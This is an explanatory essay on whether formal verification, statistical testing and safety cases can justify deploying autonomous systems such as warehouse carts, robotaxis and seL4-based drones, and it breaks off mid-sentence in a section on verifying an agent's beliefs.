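# Can a Formal Theory of Agent Behaviour Justify Deploying Autonomous Systems?

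## What does a formal guarantee about an autonomous agent say?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and software that runs a computer network unattended are examples. The boundary is not sharp. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* that a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator sets the destination. Where such a system could injure people, whoever deploys it needs a reason to expect it to behave safely. One possible reason is a formal guarantee, which is a proved or statistically supported bound on bad behaviour under stated assumptions.

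Much of the theory comes from two research fields, formal verification and agent foundations. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification (a precise statement of acceptable behaviour) in every case that a model of the system allows. Chip designers use it routinely, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) reports that it has also helped engineers find software bugs and security holes. Researchers in agent foundations seek mathematical accounts of agents' goals, beliefs, decisions and self-modification. Their theorems mostly concern idealised agents, some of which no computer could run.

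### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. At step t it receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the record so far, o₁a₁o₂a₂…, is its history. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps a history to what it does next. Legg and Hutter, in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), define it as a probability for each action given the history. The environment, μ, works the same way in the other direction and gives a probability for each observation. A trajectory is one complete run of the two together, and its probability is a product of alternating factors:

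P(trajectory) = μ(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · μ(o₂ | o₁a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁a₁o₂) · …

Suppose a warehouse cart checks an aisle and detects either clear floor or a person. A person is there on one check in ten, and the cart brakes with probability 0.999 when it detects one. The one-step trajectory "person, drive on" then has probability 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000.

The engineer controls only the π factors. For μ, the engineer has to substitute a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lets the world model return a set of probability distributions where choosing a single one would be guesswork, as with human behaviour. A guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines an agent so that it must respond even to histories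 that have probability zero. Similarly, a deployed system will still do something in a situation its designers thought impossible.

### Specifications as sets of trajectories

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. For an agent, a specification Φ is likewise a set of acceptable trajectories, and the agent meets it if every trajectory it can produce is in Φ.

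A safety property, in the technical sense, forbids some bad event, such as the cart striking a person. Any trajectory that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as the cart delivering its load. Every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies it, so no finite log can refute it. A cart that has stood still for a year might still deliver tomorrow. Adding a ten-minute deadline turns the delivery requirement into a safety property, because the cart has failed if ten minutes pass without a delivery.

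Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful in practice because the two need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever. Leaving liveness out is usually a mistake, because a useless machine can satisfy a specification made only of simple prohibitions. The programming newsletter Computer Things makes a slightly too strong version of this claim, that a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties. A parked cart breaks the ten-minute deadline, and an aircraft cannot park in mid-air.

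### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest kind is a proof that covers all cases:

for every trajectory τ that π can produce in any environment the model E allows, τ ∈ Φ.

In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing gives the traditional shorthand, M ⊨ P (model M satisfies property P), and explains that verifiers often add E to make their assumptions about the environment explicit. The checking tool returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample (an execution that breaks the property) if the result is no, and sometimes with a certificate that others can check if it is yes. A yes covers every execution of the model, but only of the model, so engineers often deliberately make E broad enough to include more than can really happen. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic, because a model broad enough to cover everything would produce so many spurious bug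 reports that verification would be useless.

The cart above cannot have an all-cases proof, because it sometimes fails to brake. It can have a probability bound:

P(violation) ≤ ε, that is, P(τ ∉ Φ) ≤ ε under π and the world model.

Some software engineers used to reject such numbers, arguing that a program fails systematically, the same way each time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, answer that the uncertainty lies in which circumstances trigger the failure and when they will occur. Such a bound does not measure severity. If Φ forbids both scratching shelves and crushing feet, ε bounds the probability that either happens. The bound is also meaningless without a unit of exposure, such as a step, an hour or a mission.

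Where nobody can derive ε from a model, testing can support a statistical bound:

with confidence 1 − α, P(violation) ≤ ε.

If the true failure probability were as high as ε, a system would pass n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so testers run failure-free trials until that number drops to α. For an ε of one in 1,000 and 99% confidence, this takes about 4,600 trials (Bishop and colleagues give 4,602). Making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many trials. Bishop and colleagues state that the calculation assumes testers notice every failure and test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use. The second assumption can easily fail for agents, because an agent changes its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. They also suggest that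 a million safe miles would show a failure rate that is "probably" below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time.

The fourth kind concerns agents that learn as they go, and it bounds their performance over time. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the usual measure, regret, which is how much expected reward the agent gives up by not following the best policy for its environment from the start:

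Regret(N) = expected reward of the best policy over N steps − expected reward of π over N steps.

The typical theorem shows that regret over N steps grows sublinearly, meaning that the average regret per step, Regret(N)/N, tends to zero. Total regret can still grow. If it grows like the square root of N and each unit of regret is a collision, a million steps may include a thousand collisions.

Worse, these theorems generally assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the standard counterexample, an agent that steps into a trap it cannot leave and loses reward at every step thereafter. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) puts it, an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so both trying it and avoiding it can be serious mistakes. According to Kosoy, most known methods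 with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Some researchers settle for asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) acknowledges that an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets this standard, since nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Newer work addresses irreparable harm directly. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) presents a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret even where a single action can be catastrophic, provided that the distribution of inputs stays fixed.

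### How risk accumulates

A small risk per step can be a large risk per day. If each of N steps independently carries a failure probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The cart's risk was one in 10,000 per look. If it looks once a second, it makes 10,000 looks in under three hours, and the chance of at least one failure in that time is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. To hold the risk for the same run to 1%, the risk per look would have to be about one in a million.

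Real steps are seldom independent, so the true probability of at least one failure can lie anywhere from p (if failures always occur together) to Np (if they never do), capped at 1. The formula still gives an upper bound if the chance of failure at the next step never exceeds p after any failure-free history. Dalrymple and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved to satisfy its specification relative to that model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε of one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

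### When the assumptions fail

All four kinds of guarantee are conditional, and what a deployer wants to know is unconditional. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the point about scientific estimates of catastrophe, where a published probability is really the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. Write H for harm and A for "the assumptions hold". Then

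P(H) = P(H | A) · P(A) + P(H | not A) · P(not A).

Neither P(A) nor P(H | not A) can exceed one, so replacing both with one gives

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given that the assumptions hold) + P(the assumptions fail).

Suppose engineers prove that the risk of harm over a mission is at most one in a million, and the assumptions of the proof are 99% credible. The overall bound is 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Tightening the proof to one in a billion leaves the bound at about 1%, while raising the credibility of the assumptions to 99.9% cuts it to about 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues reach nearly the same formula from software reliability and call the result disappointing. An expert must be 99.91% sure of a claim of one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure.

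This 1% is an upper bound and may be far above the actual risk, because it treats harm as certain once an assumption fails. Ord and colleagues give an example in which harm is unlikely even then. A report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is just over one in a million, still about a thousand times the reported figure.

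Testing without failures also lowers the worst-case figure quickly. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case figure compatible with that belief is about 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. If each mission counts as a demand, the same formula lowers the figure in the one-in-a-million example from 1% to about two in a million after some 3,700 failure-free missions. Testing alone would need millions of missions to support that figure. These reductions assume that the missions are representative of later use, which may be the assumption in doubt.

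The 1% also differs in kind from the one in a million. If an assumption is either true or false throughout, such as the assumption that the specification left nothing out, then 1% is the chance that the guarantee is void for every copy of the system at once, and that chance does not grow with each step. Risk does accumulate when an assumption can fail anew each day, as one about the weather can.

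### Where a guarantee can break

The assumptions fall into three groups: that the specification captures what people want, that the world model covers how the environment will behave, and that the deployed system matches the design in the proof. If each group is 99% likely to hold, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%.

*Sciduction* (2012), a position paper on verification methods, reports from industrial practice that specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent. A proof cannot detect what a specification omits. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2020) draws on an old software engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether the builders are building the product right, and the separate question of whether it is the right product. The world model can also fail, and Luckcuck uses the term "reality gap" for the difference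 between the environment as modelled at design time and the real one. For a car in city traffic, Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to list all the variables such a model needs.

Some direct evidence exists on how often each part fails, but it comes from ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, of which two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and eleven in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the real network and disk. They found none in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. In one system, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the code sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets.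 In another, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and none of them was a learning system. They do suggest that proof works for the parts of a system it covers, and that problems tend to occur at the limits of that coverage. A learning agent has more of these limits than a database does, because its program can change after the proof is finished. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either account in advance for how the learner will change or be repeated as it changes.

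## What would have to be shown before deployment is justified?

A guarantee bounds risk, but someone still has to decide whether the bound is low enough. Regulators and engineers mostly use one of three standards: a fixed limit on risk, a comparison with a human doing the same job, or a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These standards require different evidence, and a system can meet one while failing another.

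### Three standards of "safe enough"

The best-known fixed limit comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure, roughly one that could destroy the aircraft, must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is this strict because the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail this badly. They also cite a limit of one in a trillion per hour for a processor on urban trains. Armed forces often accept a higher risk of malfunction, because the simple design that is least likely to break down may not survive an enemy attack.

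Comparison with human performance suits jobs that people already do imperfectly. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk.

British workplace safety law mostly follows the third standard. An employer must take every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. This duty applies to nuclear sites, railways and offshore platforms. The Health and Safety Executive, a national regulator, also treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in ordinary circumstances.

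Suppose a firm's warehouse carts injure two people a year where forklift drivers used to injure six. The carts pass the human comparison, but if a cheap rubber bumper would prevent one of the two injuries, a British employer who leaves it off is probably still breaking the law. Checking the carts against a fixed limit would also require knowing how many hours they ran.

### What testing alone can show

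The rule for failure-free trials also works for running time. At a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and 95% confidence requires that chance to fall to 5%:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

| Limit on failures | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, running nonstop | Fleet of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
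| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

These are the best cases. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, and, strictly speaking, a change to the software means starting again from zero.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a requirement ten times stricter than the last row of the table. Testers would have to run 10,000 copies for an average of 114 years to see even one failure. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

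Butler and Finelli then examined one obvious alternative, which is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They took data from an experiment in which testers had removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down so much because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

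Testing faster than real time works better, but only for systems that rarely have to act. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to meet their target, while a flight control program that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years. Computers have since become much faster. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated runs are now feasible, and say the remaining doubt is whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

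Engineers can also run several separately written programs and let them vote. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a very reliable system. In experiments, voting improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

A good record on earlier projects does little to justify deployment. An assessor who starts out knowing nothing about a development method, then sees it succeed in all n of n projects, should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

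Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal limit on the reliability that testing can establish, although other authors often credit them with a limit of about one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its builders can afford to gather. Where the evidence falls short, they see three honest options: deploying the system while stating openly that confidence in it is limited, not deploying it, or setting a less demanding target and defending it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

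### How much prior evidence can add

Testing is seldom the only evidence that a system is safe. Engineers may have proved part of the design correct, or backed up a complicated controller with a simple, well-understood emergency brake. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. When failures are rare, the details that the assessor made up to complete the distribution can determine the answer.

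Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then searches all distributions that fit the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. With prior confidence θ in the goal ε, and n miles without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below a claimed limit p is

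θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, estimates how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/λ rule, where λ is the death rate per mile, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

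Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million test miles. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million, more than the classical method, which ignores prior evidence, would require. Applying the same 90% confidence to aviation's limit would cut the requirement from 340,000 years to about 86,000. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test miles, so the case for deployment rests on whatever justified that confidence.

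The method also calculates how much more testing a change requires. Suppose a car has covered the 69 million miles in one city and its owner wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that it will be at least as safe there, no more testing is needed. At 99% certainty, the second city requires about 19 million more miles, and at 80%, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new software version. Because developers update self-driving software often, they cannot simply add up the miles from every version.

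Assessors who try to be careful can still end up dangerously optimistic about a system's safety if its logs lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) prove this for a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or brakes. The monitor can brake needlessly or miss a real danger, but many logs record only that it made a mistake, not which kind. Even with better logs, if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise before they can call the braking right or wrong.

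### Robotaxis against human drivers

Only driving has enough autonomous operation to compare with human performance on a large scale. By September 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had recorded 271 million miles without a human driver. It calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

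The distance, 271 million miles, is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation assumes no deaths and a car that never changes. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even this much driving gives a weak comparison for fatal crashes. The counts for serious injuries are small too. In an earlier tally, Waymo reported that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, 35 fewer in all, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 38.

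Researchers therefore mostly compare crashes that happen more often. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the largest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles, sorts crashes into eleven types, and calculates human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

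*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest independent study. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. The researchers started with the crash reports that federal rules require from companies running automated vehicles, which include minor scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. They read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of the 736 total. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. They compared these with police-reported crashes by human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

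Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in the count of 64 crashes, the reduction is between roughly 59% and 75%, so luck does not explain the result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the result varied by city: the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, and Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

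The remaining errors point in both directions. People fail to report around half of all crashes, so the recorded human crash rate is probably too low, which makes Waymo look worse than it is. But the companies write their own crash descriptions, and any count that relies on these could miss serious crashes, which would make Waymo look better than it is. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test to the federal reports. The model classed 18% of crashes in which an airbag had opened as not worth reporting to the police, because the description never mentioned the airbag.

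Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which has nobody inside to injure. This accounts for about 42% of the gap in how often crashes hurt someone. Fewer injuries benefit the public whatever the cause, but this part of the gap does not come from better driving.

The human standard itself is open to dispute. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low" in its headline about the IIHS study. An average driver is sometimes drunk or half asleep, unlike a careful and competent one. Few studies use a stricter comparison. One of them, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), examined insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people in recent cars with modern driver assistance. These figures do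 not show how Waymo compares with consistently sober and attentive drivers.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in the cities where they had run long enough to judge. They do not establish the same for other companies. Federal rules do not require operators to report their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

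All this evidence also came after deployment, so something else had to justify the first driverless miles. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with few vehicles and expands only as safe operation supports predictions for the next, larger stage, but the developer still needs an argument for the first stage.

### A safety case in miniature

Engineers in hazardous industries usually justify deployment with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, combined practice from hazardous plants with methods for handling software design faults. Developers of large AI models have since borrowed the format.

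A small case for deploying the warehouse cart might begin with the claim that, when travelling at no more than 2 metres per second in the aisles of one named warehouse, the cart will strike a person at most once in 100,000 operating hours.

The argument is that the cart hits someone only if it fails to detect them or fails to stop in time. At top speed it travels half a metre before the brakes act and another metre while braking, and its sensor has a range of 4 metres. So if the brakes work and nobody steps out less than 1.5 metres ahead of it, the cart can hit someone only if it fails to detect them.

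Brake tests on dusty and wet floors confirm the stopping distance. The sensor missed no dummies in 3,000 trials, which by the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Site records show that someone steps into a cart's path about once in 100 hours. Multiplying these two rates gives at most one strike in 100,000 hours.

Then a reviewer notices that every dummy was standing, although workers in this warehouse kneel to reach the bottom shelves. If one crossing in 50 involves a kneeling person, and the sensor misses all of them, the cart will strike someone about once in 5,000 hours, 20 times the claimed rate. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. More trials with standing dummies would not resolve it. The firm could test with kneeling dummies, mount a second sensor near the floor, or keep carts out of an aisle while people work there. The last option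 narrows the operating conditions, so the firm would have to rewrite its claim to match.

Firms that want to deploy a system usually write its safety case themselves, so they have a reason not to look for cases, such as kneeling workers, that might undermine it. Assurance 2.0, a recent approach to writing safety cases, requires authors to record defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case) and how they dealt with each one. This helps a reviewer check the answers, but the record will still omit any doubt that nobody raised.

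### Present rules for learned components

Fisher and colleagues distinguish regulations, which an authority sets, from standards, which expert panels write to explain how to comply. In certification, an independent body checks that a system complies, which they describe as more a legal assessment than a scientific one. They reviewed existing standards in 2020 and found that most covered autonomy and uncertainty barely or not at all.

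Aviation's limit of one in a billion excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Developers of aircraft software instead follow a guidance document called DO-178, which prescribes stricter reviews, tests and records for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators demand a tiny failure probability, accept that nobody can prove it, and then certify aircraft by a method that does not establish it. Defenders of the practice reply that if nobody can demonstrate such a number, certifying without it was correct. Resolving the dispute depends on knowing how much the prescribed practices reduce failures, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that the profession had collected little hard evidence on this.

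Learned components make the problem worse because DO-178 depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and no line of code or single number in a neural network corresponds to "recognise the runway". In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that year, also non-binding, which distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service.

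Road vehicles have more standards that apply to learned components, and Salako and Muhammad review the main ones. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous their work must be. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a car that works as designed but misjudges the scene, as a vision system might in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI components, and UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous vehicle's safety claims.

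Following such standards shows that a developer worked carefully, but it does not yield a failure rate. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at its highest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the standard's users could not agree on what failure rate a developer may claim after following it.

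### A checklist

The standards differ, but a justification for deploying an autonomous system needs at least these six things.

1. A bounded use. The developer states the tasks, places, speeds, weather and people that the system will have to deal with. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends listing each task's expected inputs, outputs and likely failures.

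2. A specification. It covers the hazards that a systematic search has turned up, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the part of the finished system that meets it and to the test or proof that shows this.

3. A risk target. The developer chooses it before seeing the results and gives a unit, such as strikes per operating hour. A comparison with humans also names which humans, and counts their failures in the same way as the machine's.

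4. Evidence for the assumptions. Doubt about these can outweigh the proved risk many times over, so they deserve much of the testing budget. The evidence has to concern the version and the place in question, or give reasons why results from elsewhere carry over.

5. Monitoring. The white paper recommends a simpler, more analysable "governor" to check a learned component's output before it can move anything. Operators also need records that separate one kind of failure from another, and a rule fixed in advance for when to withdraw the system.

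6. Someone answerable. A named person or organisation accepts the remaining risk and has the power to stop the system, and somebody independent has checked the case. Where the evidence cannot reach the target, the people who will bear the risk should be able to find out who decided to go ahead and why.

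## What can be proved about an agent's software and decision rules?

Engineers have two main ways to prove that software meets its specification. In model checking, a program searches every state the system can reach. In machine-checked proof, a person writes a logical argument and a program checks each step.

### Two small examples

Suppose two warehouse carts share a narrow crossing. Each cart is away, waiting or crossing, which gives the pair nine possible states. A waiting cart may enter if the other cart is not already in the crossing. A model checker starts with both carts away, lists every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. With this rule it finds a collision after two steps and returns it as a counterexample:

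(away, away) → (waiting, waiting) → (crossing, crossing)

The carts arrived at the same moment, both detected an empty crossing, and both entered. The engineers therefore give one cart priority, so the second may enter only when the first is away. The checker now reaches eight of the nine states, all except the one with both carts crossing. Because the checker finds every reachable state, this proves that the carts in the model cannot collide at the crossing.

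The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of carts. Ten carts have 59,049 combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Model checkers have many shortcuts, but a search that checks every state becomes impractical above some fleet size.

A proof can cover a fleet of any size. Suppose the carts share one electronic token. A cart may enter the crossing only while it holds the token, and may pass the token on only while it is outside the crossing. The invariant is that exactly one cart holds the token and that any cart in the crossing is the holder. This is true at the start, when the crossing is empty and one cart has the token. Entering preserves the invariant because only the holder may enter. Passing the token preserves it because the holder is outside the crossing and the token is transferred, not copied. So two carts are never in the crossing together, however many the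 fleet has.

In a machine-checked proof, each step is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, checks it against the rules of logic. Readers then have to trust the checker and the assumptions, but not the person who wrote the proof. The theorem here assumes that the radio never delivers the token twice, and duplicated messages caused one of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems.

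### Verified software under attack

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that gives each program its own memory and controls which programs can exchange messages. seL4's developers proved in Isabelle that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. This rules out whole classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that no program running on a suitably configured seL4 can read or change another's data without permission. According to the seL4 project's own summary, the proofs also cover the binary code for ARM and RISC-V processors, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them.

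The proofs assume that the hardware works. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they also leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and they assume that the processor's caches are managed correctly. The proofs do not rule out one program inferring another's secrets from how long operations take.

These proofs took a lot of work. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the seL4 microkernel took two person-years to design and write, eleven to prove correct, and nine more to improve the proof tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of C. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, took only three person-years. One likely reason is that a compiler's job is easier to state than a microkernel's, since the compiled program must do what the source program would do.

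Tests of CompCert also show that such a proof can prevent bugs. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with random programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part without a proof and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, he found no errors in CompCert's proved middle part, though he found some in the middle part of every other compiler he tested.

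DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme to protect vehicles from hackers. It hired a red team, professionals who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The red team had the source code, all the documents and six weeks, but no physical access to the vehicles. Before the researchers changed anything, the red team could take control of a small quadcopter in flight. It could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, or sent it anywhere.

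The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it has no memory errors, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors. Jamming can still stop a message from arriving. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

In the next phase the researchers ran the quadcopter's software on top of seL4, which separated the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside Linux. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flying. Little Bird passed the same kind of test, and in February 2017 it flew under attack with a safety pilot on board. Four years later DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference,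 where attendees also failed to break in, as Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team reported.

Few verified systems have faced such determined opponents, and attackers with full source code test a system more harshly than chance failures do. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the final step, from theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument. The theorems also did not cover whether the aircraft flew sensibly. A hijacked camera could still send false data to the navigation software, because the design permits that connection.

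### Proving what an agent chooses

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, verify an autonomous aircraft's decisions separately from the rest of the machine. An autopilot handles the continuous work of flying, and a small program, which they call a rational agent, makes the high-level choices. The program has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. For example, a plan might specify that the agent should begin its descent if its goal is to land and it believes it has clearance.

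Conventional verification tries to prove □¬bad, meaning that at all times nothing bad happens. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace this with □B¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". The matching rule for choices is

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ.

If the agent believes that an action will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend to take that action. The model checker runs the agent's actual program against every combination of sensor messages the agent could receive, so nobody has to model the weather or other pilots.

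In one case, the agent replaces the pilot of an unmanned aircraft. Britain's Rules of the Air require two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated this as

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)),

and the model checker confirmed it for every combination of inputs. Both halves of the formula are about beliefs, so it can hold while the aircraft flies straight on:

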